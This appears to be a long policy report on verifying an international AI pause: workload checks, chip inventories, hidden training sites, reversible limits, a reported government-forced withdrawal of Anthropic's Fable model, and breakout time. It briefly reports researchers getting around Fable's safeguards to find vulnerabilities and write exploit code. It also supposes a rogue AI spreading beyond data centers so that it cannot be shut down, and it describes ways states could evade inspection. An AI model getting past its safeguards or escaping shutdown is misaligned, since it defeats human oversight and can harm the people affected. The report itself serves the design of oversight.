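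Workload classification means inferring the type of work from signals such as power use, temperature or network traffic. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model used such measurements to judge whether the chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was. Harack and colleagues caution that even detailed power readings cannot yet reliably identify the work, whether or not the operator tries to disguise it. Baker and colleagues consider the method too coarse to meet any of their four subgoals in full, because it cannot tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one. It would be more useful for choosing which machines to examine closely.

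### Showing that a data center runs only inference

During a pause, most data centers would keep serving existing models, and their owners would need to show that the data centers were doing nothing else. An owner could first register a hash of each approved model. The weights would enter each group of servers through a tap that records every model the servers load. The verifier would then recompute a random sample of the servers' answers with the registered weights.

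The number of checks needed hardly grows with the size of the site, as with segments of a training run. Cankaya considers a site with 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day using a model with 13 billion weights. If just 100 chips produced zero-knowledge proofs with an existing method, they could check about 11,000 of those requests. If all of them passed, the Verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

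These checks cover the requests the owner declared, so the Verifier still has to account for the rest of the chips' time. Suppose the approved model uses 100 billion weights for each token. A chip that processes 2,000 tokens a second then does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or 40% of an H100's peak. If tests show that the chip can't go much faster than this, but the records show only 1,500 tokens a second, a quarter of its time is unexplained.

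That quarter may reflect a quiet night with few users. To avoid suspicion, the owner could switch off idle chips or give them work that the Verifier can check. The Verifier can't judge how busy a chip is from its arithmetic alone, because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Cankaya therefore proposes to simulate the use of memory and memory bandwidth as well.

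Training is harder to check than inference. An inference service can run on separate groups of a few hundred chips, each behind its own tap. A large training run connects thousands of chips, so either one perimeter has to enclose them all or the taps have to cover the much faster cables between chips. Cankaya expects that such taps would have to record random samples of the traffic, and engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work well enough at those speeds. Checking training also requires more storage, because the Verifier needs many snapshots of a training run but only one copy of the weights for inference.

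Hidden training also produces less traffic at the perimeter than a hidden service for users would, because it can run for months and produce a single file. The owner couldn't move that file out without passing the tap, and if it used the new model to answer outside requests, the answers would not match the registered weights. But the owner could keep the file inside until it was ready to leave the agreement. Inspectors could destroy the file by verifiably wiping the machines' memory, if they did it often enough.

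Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference, because the model generates its practice attempts by inference. Suppose it makes 100 attempts of equal length and the developer trains on the best 10. If each token takes two operations per weight to generate and six to train on, generating the attempts takes 200 of every 260 operations, or 77%. This is the same kind of calculation as answering customers, so power readings or a bandwidth limit might not distinguish the two.

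The weights would. Chips that generate practice attempts regularly receive updated weights, whose hash would no longer match that of an approved model.

This check fails if the owner uses an approved model to train a different one. Thousands of monitored chips could run the approved model without changing it, while the owner trains a second model elsewhere on the best answers. Every recomputed answer at the monitored site would still be correct. To prevent this, an agreement would have to restrict what the owner does with the text as well as which model produces it. In Cankaya's design, an AI inspector in the sealed room could check the sampled text for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of attempts at the same problem. Its judgments would be less certain than a comparison of hashes, and Cankaya lists the risk that someone could deceive the inspector as an open problem.

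### How long it would take

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with detailed rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think a crash program could provide politically workable checks at a few important data centers in about a year, and that stronger checks covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work. They expect monitoring devices outside the chips to be quicker to introduce than new chips, perhaps taking several months instead of several years.

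Their plan relies on a data center that both sides have verified. They would build it together, preferably in a neutral country, inspect all its hardware and guard it jointly. The Prover would bring its records and the Verifier its secret tests, and only the results would leave. Either side might keep the power to wipe or destroy the machines if someone attacked the site. States could also move some of their ordinary AI chips there. A state that left the agreement would then risk losing its chips, which would give it a reason to stay.

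Construction could plausibly begin right away, but nobody has publicly shown how to secure such a site against the most capable governments. Harack and colleagues say it is not yet clear that anyone can build one. Their estimate of one to three years is therefore an informed judgment, unsupported by any prototype, about a system whose central part is unproven.

Cankaya's design would make that part smaller. The sealed room might need only three server racks, and it would be in the Prover's own building, so the records would never leave. Harack and colleagues had left open whether several devices built by parties that distrust each other could replace a single trusted tap, and the design offers an answer on paper.

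Baker and colleagues found a plausible response to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around checks on or near the chips until research has made substantial progress. Scale is also an obstacle, because accurate monitoring might need millions of devices, one for every AI chip. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but leave more unexplained. Staff interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

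In 2024, Scher and Thiergart also judged that many of the best technical methods were not yet feasible, but they argued that inspectors with enough access to data centers could often substitute for them. States that wanted an agreement within a year would probably have to start with on-site inspectors, taps at a few large data centers, and a sizable share of compute left unexplained everywhere else. Based on the account at the start of this section, that might be enough to rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a 20,000-chip cluster, but not one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

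## How could undeclared chips and hidden training runs be found?

A state could pass every check inside its declared data centers and still train a forbidden model on chips it never declared. To rule that out, the other parties need their own estimate of how many AI chips exist and who has them, and ways to search for any missing from the declarations.

### Counting the chips that already exist

An inventory would start with each manufacturer handing over its production and sales records. The parties would then trace the chips from buyer to buyer until they reached a building that inspectors could visit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a rough public version of the first stage. It estimates total sales from earnings reports, analysts and news stories, then divides the chips among the buyers. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned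 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their records would cover most of it.

Inspectors could check the manufacturers' figures against their suppliers' records. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and TSMC does most of the packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Suppose each chip needs six units of memory, and a company reports making 1 million chips, but the memory makers report selling it 6.3 million units. The extra 300,000 units would be enough for 50,000 more chips. These units may be spares or rejects, but the company would have to account for them.

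Customs and bank records could also help find undeclared chips. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest looking for regions that import far more chips than their declared data centers need. Banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, much as they report suspected money laundering. But customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself, and a shell company can hide the real buyer.

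*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how much public information reveals about who owns frontier AI chips and where they are. Of the 20.2 million chips in the paper's worldwide total, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner and had identified facilities housing about 15% of the total.

The 20.2 million figure appears to count H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, rather than physical chips. Epoch AI elsewhere describes 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a similar total of about 22 million. One of Google's newer chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, so inspectors could not work out from this total how many chips to look for. The total is also an estimate of past deliveries, and it is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips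 in the third quarter of 2026.

Knowing who owns 15.7 million of the chips doesn't establish where they are or who uses them. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's, even if OpenAI or Anthropic is their only user, and American companies often build data centers abroad. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

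The 15% figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), when the project covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that by September 2026 the project covered 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites. By late November, Epoch AI listed 99 sites.

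This rise shows how much a small research group can locate using satellite images, building permits and company documents, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the same methods would work against a government that was hiding something. Most of the sites are in the United States. Only three of the 86 were in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Much of the other 56% may be in ordinary data centers that nobody is hiding but Epoch AI has not yet studied, especially those using less than 100 megawatts (MW), which Epoch AI says are harder to find.

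### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to account for because inspectors can start tracking them before anyone can hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would follow every chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. If 1,000 chips left the packaging plant and 990 arrived, inspectors would know which ten serial numbers to look for. The parties would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the system and would stop production at any factory they couldn't track. Wasil and colleagues add that future chips could report their own location.

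American export controls partly test how well governments can track chips today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be a third of China's AI computing power.

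Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It added up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate channels, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It separately estimated sales on China's gray market from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The first method gave about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25%, but it considers 10% to 80% plausible.

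An inventory check can show that chips are missing without showing where they went. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That left about 50,000 processors unaccounted for, though Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

Fewer chips should go missing under an agreement that included China than under the export controls. The controls are an American policy that China has no reason to help enforce, and reselling the chips inside China is legal. Many of the smuggled chips may also be in commercial data centers that a Chinese government would be willing to declare. But the sales records for the smuggled chips list the wrong final owner, so an inventory built from those records would start out wrong by several hundred thousand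 H100-equivalents.

### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three problems: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They conclude that, of the three, the search for undeclared chips stops working first as the amount of computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

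Inspectors at a monitored site can cut the power if every other check fails, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Both options remain available however small a forbidden training run becomes. There is no equivalent for a hidden site, which must be found before anyone can shut it down. Finding it gets harder as forbidden runs fit in smaller sites, because smaller sites look more like the buildings around them and there are more such buildings to check.

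Smaller requirements might eventually make secret chip factories practical too, since a state could manage with simpler chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to spot than the data center it supplied. If the parties tracked all new chips, they would need to search for existing ones only once, when the agreement began.

The analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards and assumes that each government enforces the rules at home, which a rival would also have to verify.

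### What a satellite can see

Data centers are recognizable from above mainly by their cooling equipment. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each site and the time the site would need for a training run at 40% utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | 3 days | 289 days |
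| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-meter container | 289 days | 79 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but it needs cooling equipment usually found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Cooling towers on a small building are therefore a good reason to look more closely.

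Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to find data centers in satellite images. It recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts, but a government that hides a site, for instance underground, may keep even a larger one from being found. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

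Whether a 10 MW limit is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. A 5 MW site would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives inspectors time to find it by other means. The same site would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in six days.

### Power records, inspections and informants

Electricity records might reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. AI chips draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to check. Above 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use about as much electricity. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, and a site with its own generators won't appear in them.

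Power records are most useful when combined with satellite images. Suppose each method wrongly flags 5% of 100,000 ordinary buildings. Either one alone would produce 5,000 false leads, but if their errors are unrelated, both would flag only about 250 of these buildings. However, investigating only the buildings that both methods flag would miss any hidden site that evades even one of them.

Inspectors could then visit the suspicious buildings through challenge inspections, in which one party demands access to a particular place at short notice, whether or not the other has declared it. Such visits need good leads, because inspectors who chose 100 of 10,000 to 30,000 small data centers at random would have at most a 1% chance of picking the one hiding a forbidden run.

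Informants could supply better leads. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received $83 million after revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. If each worker on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 50 workers would have a 39% chance of being exposed, and one with 1,000 workers would almost certainly be exposed. But real workers aren't independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and cut off their contact with outsiders. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview AI workers in person, so that nobody has to risk seeking them out.

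Spying on network traffic has limited promise for finding hidden training runs, because the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building and the owner can disconnect the whole site from the internet. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm suspicions about a particular site, including an underground one, but are poorly suited to searching a whole country.

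### Training spread over many small sites

A state might also avoid building any large site. MIRI's draft treaty doesn't require owners to register groups of up to 16 H100s, so an evader could keep thousands of these groups in different places and connect them over the internet, with each group training on its own share of the data. The draft forbids this, but inspectors who found one small group would have trouble proving that it belonged to a larger network.

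MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarizes research on whether such a network could train an advanced model. The draft had assumed that connections slower than 25 gigabits a second would be impractical for training. To test this, a MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator that extends their results to larger networks. The simulator covers networks with several layers of sites and networks that divide one model among several sites. The researcher concluded that the draft left a loophole that would let an evader train models on the scale of today's most advanced ones.

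MIRI's remedy is to limit memory as well as computing power. Under the new wording, owners must also register any group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would probably make hidden training harder, because a trillion-weight model takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, before counting anything else that training has to store. The model would not fit in one unregistered group, so the evader would have to split it among several, which would need to exchange data throughout the run.

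According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret run and requires five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to set up and maintain every site, and any technician could reveal the network. Challenge inspections might also uncover a link from one site to the others. MIRI therefore thinks the network is highly unlikely to stay secret.

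That conclusion is plausible but hard to check. The summary omits the cost in dollars and the size of the run in FLOP, and nobody has trained a model at this scale over such a network, so the results depend on extrapolation. Better methods of distributed training would also weaken the limit. MIRI's strongest countermeasure may be the initial inventory, because an evader can build the network only if the inventory misses enough chips. Ten thousand sites with 16 H100-equivalents each would need 160,000, or about 0.8% of the 20.2 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's paper.

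### The estimate in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, thinks an inventory could miss about twice that share. Its July 2026 scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", describes a future in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips.

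Most chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide. Under the plan, the two governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both would also send auditors to chip factories to make sure new chips went only to licensed customers. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could declare.

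Neither percentage conflicts with Epoch AI's 44%, which covers only the sites that outsiders have studied so far. The gap shows how much the estimate relies on governments and companies sharing their records. Those records may be wrong, as they are for smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates make up about 3% of the world's stock. One of the parties to the agreement would also control the records of chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. And a government that expects an agreement can start setting chips aside before it signs, when no auditors are watching.

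The AI Futures Project argues that cheating would still not be worth the risk. In its scenario, the group gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of both escaping detection and progressing fast enough to win. A reader objected on the group's blog that China could benefit even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. On this view, cheating could be tempting despite the low chance of success. The objection is weaker if discovery would end the agreement or bring heavy penalties, since the cheater would then have something to lose.

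### Why the percentage can mislead

Finding 98.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would still leave about 303,000 hidden. Working together at 40% utilization, these chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours and 10²⁶ in about ten days. In 48 days, they could match the compute used to train Grok 4. Chips scattered over many sites would be slower, but they could run for much longer.

Plan A can tolerate this many hidden chips because the monitored projects keep advancing. The secret project would have less than a sixtieth of their computing power, and Plan A calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The ratio of hidden to monitored chips is therefore a sensible measure in that scenario. In a pause, the monitored projects stand still, so the useful measure is how much the hidden chips can do before someone finds them.

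A lower percentage of hidden chips doesn't necessarily mean less danger. If the world's stock grew to 200 million H100-equivalents and inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden 303,000 would fall from 1.5% of the total to 0.15%. The secret project would still have the same computing power, and better algorithms would let it do more with it.

Negotiators could instead choose the size of training run they want to prevent, then calculate how many chips could go undetected. A hidden project would need at least a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if it had no more than about 7,900 H100-equivalents, or 0.04% of the 20.2 million. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be 79.

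An inventory based on sales estimates can't be that precise, because a 1% error in the world total would be 202,000 H100-equivalents. The parties would need to verify declared chips by serial number and physical count, and use searches and informants to find the rest. Even the larger allowance would fit in a single building using about 8 MW, which is slightly too small for satellites to detect reliably.

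## Which limits on AI capability can be undone?

States that had a fair idea of each other's chips and models could agree to use less of what they have. The mildest limits, such as closing some users' accounts, take minutes to reverse, while replacing dismantled chips could take years. Before choosing a limit, states would want to know how much capability it removes and how much warning they would have if a rival lifted it.

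*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three activities that governments may need to restrict: training, post-training and inference. Which restriction matters most depends on what developers have already built. If a dangerous model exists, limiting training is too late to prevent it, so governments have to restrict how people run or modify it.

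### From blocking users to dismantling chips

The times in this table are rough estimates for an owner that has kept its staff, code and data and needs nobody else's permission.

| Limit | What it removes | What remains | Time to restore | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users or functions | Some people's access, or some uses | The full model for everyone else | Minutes to hours | The blocked users |
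| Withdrawing a model | All outside use | The weights, which the owner can still run | About a day | Customers and the developer |
| Returning to an earlier model | Whatever the newer model does better | The older model in service and the newer one's weights | About a day | Customers who need the newer abilities |
| Capping inference | Some of the copies running at once | Full ability on any one task | About a day, or longer if outside hardware enforces the cap | Users, who wait longer or pay more |
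| Idling chips | All work on those chips | The chips and the weights | Hours to days | Chip owners |
| Locking weights away | The owner's use of the model | The means to train it again | Hours with the key; otherwise as long as retraining | The developer |
| Deleting weights | The model, if no copy survives | The means to train it again | Weeks to months | The developer |
| Dismantling chips | Computing power for any purpose | The weights, which other chips can run | Months to years | Chip owners and their customers |

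*Deployment Corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, describes many of the milder limits for companies that discover a danger after releasing a model. A company can combine several limits. In one hypothetical case, criminals and political operatives misuse a model after its developer raises the number of prompts it accepts per hour. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the culprits.

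Withdrawing a model is more disruptive the longer it has been in service. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that is part of many other products, because a sudden shutdown could break those products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. A company can replace the withdrawn model with an earlier one if the earlier one doesn't have the same problem. If the company isn't sure, it may have to withdraw several versions.

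An inference cap mostly limits how many copies of a model can work at once. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip, a cluster of 20,000 H100s produces about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. A cap at 10% of that would still allow about 35,000 attempts a day at problems that take 10 million tokens each. The cap would hold back a company that wanted a million AI workers much more than one that wanted an answer to a single hard question.

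Idle chips are easy to switch on again, but their owner can't recover the lost time. At $31,000 per chip, the 20,000-chip cluster costs $620 million. If chips stay useful for five years, each idle year wastes about $124 million of that.

Locking weights away, for example by encrypting them and giving another party part of the key, protects against a quick change of mind. But an owner with enough chips can train a replacement without unlocking the original weights. Retraining takes 145 days in the earlier example of 20,000 H100s. Deletion imposes the same delay, provided the owner also deletes every snapshot from the training run. A snapshot from 90% of the way through would cut the 145 days to about 15.

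Deletion also causes a shorter delay as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, a developer that deleted a model and waited two years could train an equally good one on the 20,000 chips in 18 days.

Dismantling chips addresses this problem by slowing training. With 2,000 chips instead of 20,000, the 145-day run would take about four years. The owner could buy new chips, so the delay depends mainly on how many the factories can supply. The building is a smaller obstacle, and Finke cites a frontier data center built in about four months. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips and see no technical obstacle to shutting factories down in a way that rivals could confirm.

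### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government forced a withdrawal in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either one.

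Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed in service (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The shutdown took only hours, and Rozenshtein calls its practical effect a global kill switch (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

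The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to set interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

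The letter treated use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the regulations reach that far, because users see only the model's answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

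The government and Anthropic also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities.

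On June 26 the government let selected American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable to the public the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. Fable came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

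Officials used a milder limit on another company that month, asking OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported.

The case shows how quickly a government can withdraw a model worldwide when the developer is within its jurisdiction and still controls the weights. Restoring the model was also quick once the government agreed. Most of the 19 days were spent reviewing the evidence, building the new filter and negotiating.

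The Fable withdrawal is much weaker evidence about rollback under an agreement between states. No foreign state verified it. Foreign officials could see that Fable was no longer available to the public, but not whether Anthropic's American staff were still using it, which the order, as Anthropic described it, did not forbid. The United States also asked other countries for nothing in return and could end the limit whenever it chose.

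### Removing one ability from a model

A more precise limit would remove a dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens, and leave the rest of the model in service. Machine unlearning attempts this by changing the weights so that the model performs badly on the chosen subject. By contrast, developers usually make models refuse dangerous requests by training them on people's ratings of their answers. *Deployment Corrections* points out that this steers a model away from dangerous answers without directly removing the ability to give them.

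Unlearning would be attractive in an agreement because customers would lose little. But whoever holds the weights can train the model again, so the value of unlearning depends on how much training would bring the removed ability back. If retraining took a hundred-thousandth of the computation in a 10²⁶ FLOP run, 1,000 H100s could do it in about 42 minutes.

Some researchers have tried to build models that resist such retraining. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited two of these attempts but gave the technology their lowest readiness rating, meaning it lacked even working prototypes. Unless developers can show that relearning is expensive, a rival government should treat unlearning as a restriction only on users. It may stop customers from using the ability, but the owner or anyone who stole the weights could restore it.

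### What nobody can take back

All these limits depend on the owner controlling every copy of the model. *Deployment Corrections* leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, because developers can't enforce most restrictions on them. Developers can't control stolen copies either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open question how far AI could spread before a global halt became infeasible.

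A model might also spread by itself. Barnett and colleagues think governments could shut down a rogue AI fairly easily if it ran only in data centers, but they aren't sure anyone could shut down one that had spread to personal computers. They suggest studying last resorts such as switching off parts of the electrical grid.

Distilled models survive the deletion of the model they learned from. This is a particular problem if the owner knows the deletion date in advance. A cluster of 20,000 H100s could use the model due for deletion to generate a trillion tokens of text in about seven hours, and the text would take up only a few terabytes. The owner could then delete the weights in front of inspectors and later train a smaller model on the text.

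Published training methods also can't be taken back, nor can results that a model has already produced. If a model has found a flaw in widely used software, withdrawing the model doesn't erase people's notes about the flaw. For example, Amazon's researchers still had their report after Anthropic switched Fable off.

Rollback works best soon after a developer finishes a model, when few people have copies of it or large collections of its answers, and few businesses depend on it. But at that point, developers and governments may not yet know that the model is dangerous.

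### Defining a pause by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would base the limits on breakout time, an idea from the Iran nuclear deal. Governments would permit only models and quantities of chips that left a skilled, well-funded team at least two to three years from dangerous capabilities. The proposal defines these as either the ability to carry out biological attacks on people or full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help.

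AI models help build their successors, so progress should speed up as models approach the dangerous level. A pause at today's frontier might therefore leave a cheater little progress to make before reaching that level. The target of two to three years includes a margin for error. If governments aimed for three years and were badly wrong, they might still have one year to respond, but the same error with a one-year target might leave them only four months.

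States could agree to allow more capable models but fewer chips, or the reverse. In the proposal's example, allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing only the older Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The proposal favors deleting the weights of at least GPT-6 and the 5.1 versions of Mythos and Fable, on the grounds that models this capable would probably greatly accelerate AI research.

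The limits could also tighten during the pause. If someone leaked a method that made algorithms 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order the deletion of the best permitted model. If a rogue developer published a model above the permitted level, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

The target would be hard to reach. The proposal itself estimates that full recursive self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, and that the best open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can delete the open models, so a cheater could always start from them. Deleting every closed model that is ahead of them would add at most six to eight months, for a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months. Only part of that range meets the two-year minimum, and none of it reaches three years.

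The rest of the time would have to come from reducing the number of chips. If the pace of progress were proportional to computing power, halving the chips would double the breakout time. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because progress also depends on researchers and their ideas.

Switching chips off would add almost nothing to breakout time, since a state that left the agreement could have them running again within days. The limit would have to count every chip the state could seize when it left. To lower that number, the state would have to dismantle chips or move them somewhere it couldn't easily recover them. A pause that relied on breakout time would therefore need some of the least reversible limits in the table.

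Breakout time for AI is also hard to measure. Iran's was easier to estimate because enriching a kilogram of uranium to a given level takes a known amount of work. No similar formula gives the time needed to reach a dangerous capability with a particular model and number of chips. Barnett and Scher list this as a research question, and the September proposal says its own estimates have wide margins of error. Two governments could therefore agree to require a breakout time of two years and still disagree about whether that meant removing GPT-6.

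### Easy to accept, easy to abandon

A limit that is easy to reverse is easier to accept, but it gives the other side less assurance. A developer loses some sales if it withdraws a model for a month, but deleting the model destroys the product of months of computing. Reversible limits also let governments act on uncertain evidence, since a false alarm can be corrected. Barnett and Scher suggest that a global "off switch" for AI could have several levels, halting different activities for different lengths of time. But easy reversal also helps a government that never intended to keep its promise. If a rival has only withdrawn a model, other states can count on only about a day's warning before it is back in use.

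Lifting a limit can be dangerous even when nobody cheats. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, supports giving governments the means to restrain AI and thinks even temporary restraint could help. But Carlsmith also worries about overhangs, in which progress builds up during the restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. For example, a pause that left chip factories running could end with far more computing power available than when it began.

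A rule requiring notice before any party lifted a limit would give everyone time to prepare. Four months' notice would be roughly as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. That notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, according to figures cited by Finke. The rule would help only against a state that left openly and followed the procedure, since a state could also restart its chips without giving notice.

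Short warning of cheating is less worrying if both sides can restart equally fast. Gan models two countries of equal capability and finds that an agreement between them holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose both countries have withdrawn their best models but kept the weights and chips. If one resumes work and the other notices within a week, the cheater is only about a week ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that agreements relying on verification would probably be more stable overall if they made it harder for a defector to build a large lead, even though the possibility of sudden defection may make them look unstable.

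Deleting a model gives more warning of an open breakout than withdrawing it from service does, but it also increases the reward for secretly keeping a copy. If two countries promised to delete a model and one hid the weights, it could run the model at once, while the honest country might need months to retrain it. If both had only withdrawn the model, the honest country could have it back in service in about a day.

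## How could a state show that a model or data center is out of use?

A government that switches off chips or withdraws a model gains little from an agreement unless its rivals believe it has done so. It might claim that certain chips are off, that they can't run without someone else's permission, that it serves only a permitted earlier model, or that it no longer has a model's weights. Inspectors would need different evidence for each claim. For example, a sealed power switch can show that a building's chips are idle, but the owner may still have the weights on a drive in another city.

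### The chips are off

Chips can't run without electricity, so inspectors could have the operator cut power to the computing halls by opening the main switch, locking it open and putting a numbered seal on it. The operator would then do the same for the backup generators and batteries. A camera would film the switch, and a meter would record any current. On later visits, the inspectors would check the seals for damage and compare what they found with the camera and meter recordings.

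Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures showing that nuclear inspectors already use more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors at the facilities they monitor. Under their draft treaty, if inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would continually confirm that they stayed off. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to either periodic inspections or continuous monitoring of data centers.

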